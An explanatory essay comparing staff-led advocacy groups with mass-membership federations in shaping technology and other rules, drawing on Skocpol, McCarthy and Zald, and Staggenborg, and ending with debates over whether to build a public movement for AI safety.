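# Staff-Led Advocacy and Mass-Membership Movements in the Making of Technology Rules

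## Two ways of organizing, and how each tries to change a rule

Advocacy organizations are private groups that press governments to adopt, change or drop a policy. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers?*, use a definition that also requires the group's goal, if achieved, to conflict with someone else's interests or values. Technology rules easily meet this condition. A privacy law costs advertisers money, a safety test delays a product, and the companies harmed by such rules have advocates of their own.

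Such groups come in two basic forms. In a staff-led group, paid staff and a board set the positions and tactics, and foundations or large donors usually provide the money. In a membership group, the members have a recognized role in decisions and supply much of the money or labor. A federation is a layered membership group in which local bodies pass decisions up to a national one.

Scholars have older names for both forms. In 1973 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald wrote of the "professional social movement organization". In Kleidman's (1994) summary of their work, paid staff found and run such organizations, and raise money where older movements recruited volunteers. *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson 2000) calls the layered form a "representatively governed federation" and finds that most American membership associations had settled on it early in the country's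 history. According to *Diminished Democracy* (Skocpol 2003), the staff-led form has since gained ground.

### Four questions

To place a real group, it helps to ask who pays, who decides, who does the work, and who can remove the leaders.

The Children's Defense Fund, which lobbies in Washington for poor children, is the textbook case of staff-led advocacy. Theda Skocpol recounts in The American Prospect's *Associations Without Members* that its founder, the civil rights lawyer Marian Wright Edelman, raised money from large foundations between 1968 and 1973 and then hired researchers and lobbyists. Edelman did not need dues-paying members to start. Foundations that fund such groups are patrons, meaning that they pay for advocacy without being among the people the advocates claim to speak for. The classic federations, by contrast, got most of their money from dues and from selling newsletters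 and supplies to their own members and clubs.

Staff often make the decisions and do the daily work even in groups that have members. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest?* (2006) describes a researcher's survey, conducted between 2001 and 2004, of national advocacy charities with open membership. Most of the 368 groups that replied said the main requirement for joining was contributing money. Staff controlled nearly every major function, and 80 percent of the groups did not survey their members or constituents to learn what they thought. The figures are two decades old and self-reported, but they show that membership can involve little more than contributing money.

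The question about removing leaders is the most useful of the four, because the answer is usually in the bylaws. Most states let a nonprofit's founders choose whether voting members elect the board or the board reappoints itself and picks its own successors. Self-perpetuating boards are the norm, especially among charities, according to law professor Brakman Reiser's *Dismembering Civil Society* (2003). Founders choose them mostly for practical reasons. Having voting members takes time and money, and founders correctly suspect that members would not prevent the scandals that make the news.

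A nonprofit can call people members without giving them a vote. California law lets it use the word for people who are not members in the legal sense (Public.Law, *Corporations Code section 5332*). Legal membership depends on a right to vote, for example for directors (Epsten, *Corp. Code §5056. Member*). People without a vote can still leave. *Looking for ‘Voice’ in Business and Citizen Groups* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that unhappy members mostly quit where many similar groups compete, but demand and get a real say where a group has no competitors.

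A group's four answers can be mixed, so real groups fall along a spectrum. In the 1990s AARP, the association for older Americans, had more than 33 million members, but The American Prospect says that it was not democratically controlled and that only 5 to 10 percent of its members belonged to chapters. The National Organization for Women had about 280,000 members and 800 chapters at its 1993 peak, but no elected tier between the chapters and the national center. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, near the other end of the spectrum, had 826,000 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955, with representative bodies in every state.

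Groups built on email lists are harder to classify. The political scientist David Karpf told The Journalist's Resource that membership once meant showing up at meetings, later meant writing an annual check, and now often means being on a list. When Karpf asks an audience who is on the list of MoveOn, a progressive online group, some people raise their hands, but most of them lower their hands when he asks who is a member. Staff at such groups gauge what supporters want by tracking which emails they open, act on or unsubscribe from, and by running quick weekly surveys, a practice that Karpf describes in Good Authority's *The reason why your inbox is flooded with political e-mail*. Staff can learn more this way about their supporters' wishes than many older groups know, but supporters still have no way to replace the people in charge.

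Purucker (2026) studied the Democratic Socialists of America, which funds itself, has a federated structure and chooses representative leaders instead of professional ones. Despite this democratic design, a group of activists tends to dominate chapter life, while many other members belong in name only.

### The legal forms

American tax and election law uses its own categories, which do not correspond to the two forms. For example, a charity can have voting members, and three people can run a social welfare nonprofit.

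Charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations after their section of the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction. In exchange, they may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation, may form "no substantial part" of what they do (Chung, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations*). Because that phrase is vague, most charities are allowed to choose a numerical limit instead, though few do. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out this limit as 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. Only a quarter of that allowance, or $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means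 urging the public to press lawmakers (Political Law Briefing, 2026). Private foundations, which typically draw on one or a few donors and make grants to others, owe tax on any money they spend on lobbying.

Donors to a social welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), generally cannot deduct their gifts, but the IRS says the group may lobby without limit, even as its sole activity. It may also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not its primary activity. What counts as political activity is unsettled. In 2025 a federal court questioned whether the IRS's test is too vague to be constitutional, according to Mondaq's *Courts Revisit the Rules for Section 501(c)(4) Political Activity and Exempt Status*. Labor unions and trade associations fall under other sections of the tax code but have much the same freedom. Chung says advocates commonly run both a charity and a social welfare nonprofit,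 which they may do as long as the charity's resources are not used for campaigning.

Super PACs, which grew out of two court rulings in 2010, exist to influence elections. Under the rules in the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may take unlimited money from people, companies and unions, but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate spending with them. Anyone registering one must name a treasurer and a bank, but registration does not involve members. Similar rules typically apply in state elections, according to Covington's *Forming and Operating Super PACs* (2025). Super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, and a group active in one election may be gone by the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016).

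### One clause, two groups

Suppose Congress is considering a bill on software that screens job applicants. Two groups want the same clause, which would require an outside auditor to test the software and publish the results before a company sells it. The example and its figures are invented.

The Institute is a charity with ten employees and $2 million a year, nearly all of it from three foundations. It has chosen the numerical lobbying limit. The League is a social welfare nonprofit organized as a federation of 200 local chapters. Its 40,000 members each pay $50 a year, which also comes to $2 million, but the chapters keep half and only six people work in the national office.

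The Institute's director reads the bill on a Monday. By Friday, two analysts have written a memo, the board chair has agreed by phone, and the Institute has a position. At the League, a chapter in Ohio passes a resolution, the state conference amends it, and delegates adopt it at the national convention seven months later. As Bolleyer and Correa note, researchers on parties and interest groups have long argued that members who take an active part in decisions can make an organization less efficient. In seven months, a committee could finish its work on the bill without hearing from the League. But the delay also has a benefit. Several delegates have worked in hiring, and they spot that the clause would let the seller pick its own auditor, which nobody at the Institute had noticed.

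Real staff can move even faster than the Institute's staff. When Wisconsin's governor proposed in February 2011 to limit public employees' bargaining rights, online groups with no established staff operation in the state capital reassigned key people within 48 hours, according to Karpf's *Disruptive Hybridity* (2014).

Next, the committee's lawyers want draft text for the bill. The Institute's lawyer sends eleven lines that define "auditor" and fit the bill's numbering, so an aide can paste them in. The League's office cannot produce comparable text, so it borrows the Institute's draft, with the fix about who picks the auditor. But it can supply 300 written accounts from members whom the software turned down, sorted by congressional district. The draft and the accounts are both access goods, which are things officials want enough to grant a hearing in exchange.

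Over the spring, the Institute's staff get 22 meetings, nearly all with committee aides in Washington. The League's staff get nine, but its chapter members also make 60 visits to their representatives' local offices. Some of those representatives have never heard of the Institute.

Both groups testify. A hostile committee member asks the Institute's research director who pays her salary and whom she represents. Three foundations pay her and she represents nobody in particular, which sounds awkward in a video clip. The League's president can answer those questions easily, but when she is asked how an auditor would test for bias against groups too small to measure, she can't answer and has to promise a written reply.

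By September the software industry has turned several votes against the clause. The Institute can spend up to $62,500 urging the public to write to Congress before it owes tax on the excess, so it buys a few advertisements and concentrates on newspaper articles. The League has no such cap, and its chapters fill town halls in 70 districts, although mobilizing them takes three weeks. A federation's chapters can also disagree publicly. Members of one Texas chapter tell their congressman they dislike the whole bill, and he quotes them on the floor.

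The night before the vote, the bill's sponsor offers to keep the clause if the two groups accept an exemption for sellers with fewer than 200 customers. She needs an answer by midnight. The Institute's director says yes within twenty minutes. The League's president has a convention resolution that mentions no exemption, and she faces re-election in the spring. She hesitates because the delegates can replace her if she misjudges, whereas the director answers only to his board. She tells the sponsor that she cannot endorse the deal but will not fight it. Congress passes the bill with the exemption.

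An agency then has eighteen months to write the detailed rule, including who counts as an independent auditor. There is no vote to rally people around and little press coverage. The limit on charities' lobbying covers only legislation, so the Institute can put as much work into the rule as it can fund, and it files a 40-page comment. League members file 6,000 comments, most of them identical. The researcher Stuart Shulman, whom Karpf quotes, has warned that mass comments like these overwhelm agencies with redundant material and drown out more substantive comments. In the eleventh month, one of the three foundations changes its priorities, and the Institute lays off the analyst who wrote its comment. The League still has its dues, but its chapters have moved on to a fight over school budgets, and only a dozen people still follow the auditor rule.

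### Three yardsticks, and one measure that is easy to mistake for influence

Whether the Institute or the League did better depends on the measure. Three recur in arguments about the two forms: durability, legitimacy and policy influence. A group is durable if it keeps working on its issue after a grant ends, a founder leaves or it loses a vote. It is legitimate if it has a good claim to speak for the people it says it represents. It has policy influence if a law, rule or decision changed in a way it would not have without the group.

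Influence is what most advocates care about, but it is very hard to observe. Access, which means being heard by officials, is much easier to observe because a researcher can count meetings or read a witness list, but a meeting may change nothing. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The difficulty is that nobody can see what B would otherwise have done. If the sponsor had meant to include the audit clause all along, the Institute's 22 meetings had no influence on whether it went in. The League's town halls were decisive if they turned four votes and the clause survived by three.

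If either group's effort alone would have been enough to save the clause, it would still have survived if only one of them, the Institute or the League, had been absent. Testing the groups one at a time would therefore suggest that neither had any influence, even though the clause would have died if both had been absent.

Advocacy can also have effects where nobody measures them. The Wisconsin protesters of 2011 failed to stop the governor's bill, which passed on March 9. Karpf reports that by then the governor of nearby Indiana had decided against a similar bill for fear of the public reaction. Karpf considers it "nearly impossible" to establish the immediate impact of advocacy groups, and much of the disagreement over the two forms of organizing comes from that difficulty.

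Even the records of access cover the two groups unequally. Chung explains that federal law requires lobbying registration and disclosure from organizations with paid lobbyists whose work exceeds certain limits of time and money. A volunteer who visits her congressman's local office does not count as a paid lobbyist, so a comparison based on those filings would include much of the Institute's work but none of the League's 60 local visits.

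## The case for staff-led advocacy

Supporters of staff-led groups tend to start from the scarcity of resources. Many people have grievances, but few have the money, skills or free time to run a campaign, so a grievance usually leads to a campaign only when somebody pays for it. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) is the classic statement of this idea. It was written to explain how movements grow, not to recommend how to run them, but its reasoning is still the best foundation for the case for staff-led advocacy.

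### Why grievances are not enough

In the early 1970s, the leading American theories traced movements to shared grievances. McCarthy and Zald doubted the link because several studies had found that deprivation was a poor predictor of who joined a protest. They assumed that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters, as long as the movement is well organized and can draw on the resources of an established elite. For some purposes they went further and allowed that organizers could create and manipulate grievances.

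McCarthy and Zald's example is Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, organized older people to press for the bill. It did so only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had said that older people were not complaining about their care. McCarthy and Zald write that older people no doubt needed the money, but that the organization did not grow directly out of that need.

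The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why need alone rarely produces an organization. People benefit from a movement's victory even if they did nothing to win it, so few will give the time or money it takes. A retiree gets Medicare whether or not she campaigned for it. McCarthy and Zald's solution is for movements to seek support from "conscience constituents," people and institutions that give money or labor without standing to benefit directly from the movement's success. These constituents often have more to give than the people the movement is meant to help, and rich sympathizers give an entrepreneur a reason to found an organization even where the beneficiaries could never pay for one.

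McCarthy and Zald call groups that direct their appeals at conscience donors "professional movement organizations." In *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), they argued that paid officials, foundations and mass promotion were taking over what members used to do. As such a group's income grows, it hires more full-time staff, because lobbying, accounting and fundraising take skill. When it recruits beneficiaries, it does so for strategic purposes, as in the Medicare fight, rather than to keep the office running.

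The case for staff-led advocacy is also moral. McCarthy and Zald observe that many badly deprived groups had hardly any organizations acting for them, and that such groups get viable ones only when outsiders pay. On this view, telling these groups to fund and run their own lobby leaves them without one. The Children's Defense Fund is the obvious example, since the children it lobbies for cannot vote or pay dues.

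McCarthy and Zald acknowledged the drawbacks of relying on conscience donors, who are "fickle because they have wide-ranging concerns". People who give by mail treat a donation like any other marginal purchase, so whether they give depends on the time of year and how much money they have. A group that relies on them has to keep advertising. Putting donors and beneficiaries together in local chapters is likely to cause conflict, but a group made up only of donors has trouble explaining how it can speak for the people it wants to help.

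These claims are hypotheses, illustrated mainly with American groups on the left. A sociology reading list, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, calls some of them "clearly wrong" and others "quite useful". The theory also bears an awkward resemblance to an argument conservatives had long used to dismiss left-wing movements, that they were the work of outside agitators with outside money. McCarthy and Zald rejected much of that analysis but thought it contained "more than a kernel of validity".

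### What professionals did for the pro-choice movement

The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg examined the effects of paid leadership in a 1988 article, *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement*, which compared many of the organizations that campaigned for legal abortion in the United States. She was partly responding to Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who held that poor people's movements win through mass defiance and lose their force once they build formal organizations. According to Holland's *Movement Professionalization* (2004), Staggenborg argued that formal groups "do not necessarily defuse protest" and often do important work.

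Staggenborg distinguished between leaders who are entrepreneurs and those who are professional managers. Entrepreneurs start organizations, often without pay. Professional managers make a career of serving organizations that have a formal structure or are developing one. These managers usually care a good deal about the cause, but they "are not likely to be the initiators of social movements".

The managers were good at maintaining organizations and at applying the kinds of pressure that need trained people. Staggenborg, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024), gives the example of NARAL, a national abortion rights group. It became more professional and more formal after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and this helped it survive, lobby and litigate. Holland adds coalition work to these strengths. In Kleidman's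 summary of the 1988 article, professionals also made volunteers more effective and kept them active for longer by training and coordinating them, which is more surprising given the usual complaint that staff push volunteers aside. Kleidman's own comparison of three peace campaigns found that staff encouraged some aspects of volunteering but discouraged or replaced others.

Staff were much less important at the start. According to Staggenborg, the movement had no strong organizations before *Roe*. Its doctors, lawyers, ministers, family planning advocates and feminists lobbied and sued, but they also demonstrated and referred women to abortion providers. A feminist collective in Chicago, known as "Jane", even performed abortions. So the movement won *Roe*, its greatest victory, before professionals had become established in it. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) describes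 a similar trade-off, in which professionalization helped the abortion rights movement survive but went along with less innovation in tactics and strategy.

Persistence is therefore the strongest part of Staggenborg's evidence, although staff were not solely responsible for it. Supporters are harder to keep active after a victory, and she writes that the movement lasted after *Roe* partly because its opponents kept giving it things to do. When anti-abortion activists blockaded clinics in the late 1980s, for example, local volunteers turned out to defend the clinics. A staff-led group with quieter opponents might not have lasted as well. Survival also did not guarantee success, since the movement's organizations still existed in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*.

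Holland's study of a community group in Knoxville, Tennessee, looks more closely at what happens when the staff leave. The group formed in 1982 to defend a health care program for poor residents. It got most of its money from large foundations, but its members were people directly affected by its issues, and in the early years they voted on which issues to take up. It declined after its first paid organizer resigned. For almost a year from late 1989 it had no paid staff, and a core of volunteers kept it alive but could not take on new campaigns. It recovered after hiring an experienced director in 1991. The study covers one group, and Holland served on its board while studying it. The study is better evidence for having paid staff than for letting them make the decisions.

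### From abortion law to technology rules

Supporters of staff-led advocacy on technology add three claims: the rules depend on technical detail, the chances to write them are brief, and small teams can keep their demands narrow enough for both parties to accept.

The claim about detail is the easiest to defend. In the invented hiring-software bill, the audit clause was worth little until someone noticed that sellers could pick their own auditors. Spotting such a flaw in a bill on encryption or AI training takes people who understand both the technology and the law, and they are hard to find. For *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025) interviewed 11 senior technologists, most of whom had worked for advocacy groups, and later held a discussion with 20. They cite earlier reports that nonprofits struggle to match private-sector pay and to justify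 diverting money from their core mission. In 2016, five foundations set up $18 million in grants to support this kind of work.

Hiring a technologist is not enough, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a staff-led group where Knodel and colleagues worked, found that keeping its technologists in a separate team cut them off from policy decisions, and it eventually spread them across its other teams. Other kinds of knowledge also help. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, about 58 percent of practitioners in the field did not call themselves technologists, and advocates with backgrounds in civil rights or grassroots organizing were leading some of the main fights.

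Staff can also act faster. In the example of the same invented bill, a federation may still be consulting its chapters when the committee votes. A small team can keep a draft on file for two years and send it within an hour of being asked. Speed matters less once an agency starts the slow work of writing the detailed rule.

The claim that staff-led groups can keep their demands narrow and bipartisan is the least secure. A small team doesn't have to draw crowds or satisfy delegates, so it can ask for one clause and stay silent on everything else, which lets a Republican and a Democrat sponsor the same bill for different reasons. Competition may also encourage narrow demands, since McCarthy and Zald expected new groups in a crowded field to offer narrower goals. But staff and donors have their own politics, and opponents can attack a group's donors as easily as its platform.

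An obvious objection, even if all three claims hold, is that expertise gives a legislator a reason to act but no reason to fear doing nothing. She can safely ignore an excellent memo, but she may lose her seat if she ignores a chapter full of voters in her district. The companies on the other side also have experts, and often have jobs and campaign money to offer.

Defenders of staff-led advocacy can reply that many technical decisions are too obscure for voters to punish anyone over, and that the officials making them need help more than pressure. That seems right for the definition of an auditor, but it does not help with a bill that an industry is determined to defeat. Defenders can also point to Medicare, where professionals organized a constituency once they needed one. But a constituency organized this way can look like astroturf, a campaign whose sponsor hides behind a show of spontaneous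 public feeling. This worry is central to the best-developed case against a mass movement for AI safety. That case rests on a different answer to the objection, which is that the public already sides with the advocates and they should avoid damaging that support.

### Leicht's argument against an AI safety movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht addressed people who want rules against the gravest dangers of advanced AI, such as misuse or a loss of human control. Because of industry lobbying and an unsympathetic administration, some of them had lost faith in persuading officials directly and wanted to organize the public. Leicht thought such efforts would probably do more harm than good. He pointed to the growing campaigns of the protest group PauseAI and to the forthcoming *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and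 Nate Soares.

Leicht argues that most people who support AI regulation are not moved mainly by arguments about loss of control, so a large movement would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. He expects these causes to take over because they are simpler and politically more attractive. He calls this "movement capture", a term that more often describes patrons displacing a movement's original priorities. A legislator could then satisfy the movement with a law that does little for safety. His prediction is fairly easy to check by comparing what a group demands in its first year with what it demands in its third. A big organization that grew on the safety message alone, and stuck to it, would be evidence against it.

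Leicht argues that a mass movement can get stuck with an unworkable demand, because useful AI policy changes as the technology does. He says this would already have happened by 2025 to a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Staff can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but if a movement did the same, members who joined for that proposal might feel betrayed. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because its demand never changed. AI proposals such as whistleblower protection are too modest to rally a crowd.

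Campaigners also have no public measure of success to guide a change of course, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Some apparent victories may even backfire. For example, campaigners might celebrate if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, but Leicht thinks this change could be counterproductive.

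Later events can show whether movements cling to old demands, but disputes over whether a demand is unworkable are partly disputes about goals. A demand that companies stop building more powerful systems altogether is much less likely to become outdated than a numerical threshold, and Leicht's argument will not persuade someone who wants this unless he can also show that stopping is the wrong aim.

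Leicht also fears for the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by figures such as the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and says it worked because senators believed it was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of a wider public mood, and that sign loses its value if safety funders turn out to be behind the activists.

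This answer to the objection about constituencies is only half convincing. By Leicht's own account, the pressure that beat the moratorium came from an aroused public, so the episode is poor evidence that experts can manage alone. Bannon's push also had leadership. The prediction about astroturf can be tested by watching whether opponents cite funding to dismiss public support and whether officials listen to them. But Leicht reports that senior administration officials were already dismissing much of the advice they could link to major safety funders, so staff-led groups had this problem before anyone had built a movement.

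Leicht also sees a danger in association with fringe protest. He accepts research suggesting that radical activists can help moderates if the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do so here, because few people know the field well, protests attract more coverage than policy papers, and the same funders might support both. Opponents could then blame the experts for every protester's mistake. He also worries that a movement would politicize the debate much as a fight over job losses would. Votes and polls can show whether support splits along party lines, and meeting records can show whether established groups lose access after a protest goes wrong. Proving that a movement caused either change will be harder, because AI could become a partisan issue without one.

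Leicht still sees a role for constituencies, but he prefers narrow groups. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy organization that made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could form around workers or around artists and copyright, adding political support on one issue at a time without having to advance the whole safety agenda. They would be harder for other causes to take over, and their mistakes would do less damage to everyone else. But he says they must be able to "credibly claim to represent" the people they speak for, and a staff-led group cannot meet that condition just by hiring better experts.

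## The case for mass membership

An organization has a good claim to speak for people who have joined it, pay for it and elect its officers. Many of the largest voluntary groups in the United States worked this way from the nineteenth century until the 1960s. Theda Skocpol has used their history to make the best-known case for mass membership.

For *Diminished Democracy*, Skocpol and her research team looked for every American association, other than political parties and religious denominations, that had ever enrolled at least one percent of adults. For single-sex groups, the threshold was one percent of that sex. Brookings' *Building Community Top-Down or Bottom-Up* gives an early count of 55. According to America Magazine, the list includes both the PTA and the Ku Klux Klan, so size alone does not make a group good for democracy.

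### How the federations worked

According to Skocpol's *Voice and Inequality* (2004), more than two dozen federations each enrolled over 1 percent of American adults in 1955, and the largest enrolled 12 percent. The biggest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 local chapters, and each chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders, so a federation of that size had to find at least 180,000 volunteers every year. Skocpol's team estimates that the 20 largest federations together had 3 to 5 percent of American adults in leadership roles.

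Because there were so many posts to fill, factory workers and clerks got the chance to run meetings and handle money, and some rose to state or national office. Wealthier members who wanted to lead had to earn the respect of these workers and clerks. When President Warren Harding joined the Loyal Order of Moose, his chauffeur inducted him. Gordon Silverstein retells the story in a Washington Monthly review of Skocpol's book.

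Many people joined associations for company, recreation or help in hard times, and came to politics later. At least half of the 20 largest associations of the 1950s took part in legislative campaigns or public crusades. National organizers traveled the country recruiting local leaders to set up chapters, because a group that wanted to sway Congress needed members in many districts.

### Why managers and patrons took over

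Skocpol gives several causes for the change after the 1960s. Nearly all the old federations excluded people by race, and most separated men from women, practices that younger Americans increasingly refused to accept. The Vietnam War broke the tradition of military brotherhood that had drawn men of different classes into the same lodges. Women, who had kept many groups running, took paid jobs.

Meanwhile, advocates had more reasons to hire experts. Congress passed a burst of laws on civil rights, the environment and social programs, its staff grew, and federal courts became more willing to hear class action suits. Groups with lawyers and analysts therefore had many more officials to approach. Foundation grants and computerized mailing lists let founders pay for these experts without building chapters. According to two researchers quoted in The American Prospect, managers liked members recruited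 by mail because "they contribute without 'meddling'".

Skocpol thinks educated professionals led the move away from mass-membership groups. Her evidence comes from Massachusetts, which has long recorded the groups its state senators belong to. From the 1920s through 1960, at least four-fifths of the senators listed fraternal, veterans' or similar groups that mixed social classes. After 1965, both older and younger senators stopped listing these groups and listed advocacy groups and nonprofit boards instead.

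She does not want to return to the earlier era. Between 1960 and 1990, the number of national associations rose from about 6,000 to 23,000, the share representing business fell from 42 to 17.5 percent, and women, racial minorities and environmentalists gained advocates they had lacked. But she argues that most of the gain in influence went to people with degrees and money. She cites the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that professionally run citizen groups often beat business in legislative fights but became less likely to join campaigns for redistributive social programs. Her complaint is mainly about whom the professionals win for, though she calls the evidence on policy "spotty". Whether managers drove the members out is a separate dispute; some conservative groups, such as the National Rifle Association, hired professionals and kept their chapters.

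### The American Legion and the GI Bill

Skocpol's main example of a federation shaping a law is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. In the fall of 1943, an estimated 75,000 discharged servicemen a month were coming home to very little help, and members of Congress had introduced more than 600 bills on the subject. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, decided to write one comprehensive bill.

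On November 26 its commander, Warren Atherton, telegraphed the Legion's service officers across the country to ask for examples of veterans in trouble. Within 24 hours he had 1,536, according to The American Legion's *The GI Bill*, and three days after the telegram he was reading them to Congress. In December a former commander, Harry Colmery, drafted the bill by hand in a Washington hotel room. The Legion then sent its 12,000 local posts press releases, suggested radio interviews, letters and telegrams for congressmen, and short films for the local movie theater, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2021).

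The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but the House stalled over a provision that gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. The House passed it in May, after a national petition drive and a campaign by the Hearst newspapers. Then the House members negotiating the final text split three to three. The seventh, John Gibson, was ill at home in Georgia. The Legion had an operator telephone his house every five minutes until he answered at 11 p.m., and drove him 90 miles through a rainstorm to a plane. He broke the tie the next morning. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a rival membership group, credits its own future commander, then a congressman, with starting the search (VFW 2019).

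Congress would probably have passed something for veterans even without the Legion, since it was an election year and the cause was popular. Roosevelt's officials and members of Congress also helped write the bill, according to Milestone Documents' *GI Bill*. The Legion's influence is easier to see in the bill's generosity. Skocpol writes that university presidents and liberal New Dealers at first favored versions that would have let very few veterans go to college at public expense. The Legion's draft offered all veterans up to four years of education, and 51 percent of veterans eventually used the education provisions, according to Mettler (2009), *The Creation of the G.I. Bill of Rights of 1944*. The Legion also had a practical reason to help as many veterans as it could, since it depended on dues and hoped to recruit from the 16 million Americans who served in the war.

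Skocpol contrasts the Legion's campaign with President Clinton's health insurance plan of 1993–1994. Universal coverage was also popular, but specialists shaped a plan too complicated for most people to follow, and hundreds of business and professional groups mobilized to defeat it. The comparison overstates the Legion's achievement, because the Legion had a newspaper chain on its side and faced no comparable industry opposition. Also, a few leaders wrote the Legion's bill, while the members supplied the evidence and the pressure.

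### The climate bill of 2009–2010

Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, makes a closer comparison, between two bills that the same Congress considered during the same economic slump. One became the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The other, a cap-and-trade bill that would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, did not pass the Senate.

The climate bill's main backer was the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of more than two dozen corporate chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups. They negotiated a detailed plan among themselves and counted on business to bring in Republican votes. The companies could bargain inside the coalition while their trade associations lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to a deal, so they kept making concessions.

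Separate advertising campaigns tried to persuade the public by promising green jobs, but they left out the details. Skocpol wrote that insiders treated the public as "a kind of background chorus". In a national poll in May 2009, only 24 percent of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents were more concrete, telling families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

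The House passed the climate bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement that grew to about 900 local groups, confronted Democrats at town halls over both climate and health legislation. Health reformers could eventually respond with local campaigns of their own, which Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, had spent more than a year preparing across the country. When Democrats lost a Senate seat in January 2010 and health reform seemed close to collapse, the coalition's local groups pressed Democrats to pass it. The coalition gave up its central demand, a government-run insurance option, and kept campaigning, which counts against Leicht's fear that movements cannot drop a demand. The climate campaign had no such network, and in July the Senate's Democratic leader abandoned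 the climate bill.

Skocpol infers the health coalition's influence from where and when it applied pressure, but the Washington insiders she interviewed, especially those in the Senate, dismissed its efforts. The coalition was also not purely its members' creation, since $27 million of its $47 million came from one foundation.

The Senate's rules explain the climate bill's failure better than the recession does. A bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose a carbon cap. Skocpol herself says this made the failure, in one respect, "quite unsurprising". The climate bill needed Republican votes, while health reform could pass with only Democrats and their independent allies. Many environmentalists blamed the recession, but that explanation is weak because health reform passed in the same recession, and the climate bill moved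 faster than health reform in 2009.

By then hardly any Republicans were available. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how often legislators vote with environmentalists, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Skocpol treats this polarization as part of her argument, because Republicans feared primary challengers and no bargain with business could protect them. But polarization also limits what her comparison can prove, since the health coalition worked mostly on Democrats who already leaned toward yes, and nobody knows whether a similar network could have moved a coal-state senator. The Tea Party, though it also had wealthy backers, is better evidence that organized voters can change minds, because Republicans who had once backed carbon caps, such as John McCain, abandoned them under its pressure.

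### Mobilizing and organizing

A local network is only useful if people keep working when a bill looks lost. The political scientist Hahrie Han studied how groups develop such people in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), and she distinguishes mobilizing from organizing. Mobilizing means "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action", as quoted in Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*. Organizing tries to change what people want to do and are able to do, so that they recruit and lead others. A mobilizer might email 10,000 supporters a link to a petition, while an organizer might ask one supporter to host a meeting, discuss with her afterwards how it went, and then ask her to train the next host.

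Han compared chapters with high and low levels of engagement in two national associations, which she gave the pseudonyms People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. According to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, she interviewed chapter leaders, gathered data on what they did to reach their goals, and ran survey experiments. Data, technology and luck all helped, she told Good Authority, but the most engaged chapters stood out because they gave people experiences that changed their sense of what they could achieve, alone and together. These chapters used both mobilizing, to get numbers, and organizing, to get commitment.

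An earlier survey of local Sierra Club groups, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010), similarly found that leadership and internal practices mattered alongside money and favorable surroundings. It measured success by public recognition, member engagement and the development of leaders, while Han measured engagement. Neither study shows that active chapters change more laws. Han also did not assign methods to chapters, so some may have organized more because their members were keener to begin with.

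### The argument for a movement on AI

In the 2014 lecture *Making sense of the past and future politics of global warming*, Skocpol urged climate advocates to build alliances far beyond Washington before the next opportunity in Congress. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, now makes much the same case. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), a post that is also a fundraising appeal, Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing on AI risk convincing but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no constituents have written to her about it. They say they met this problem in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

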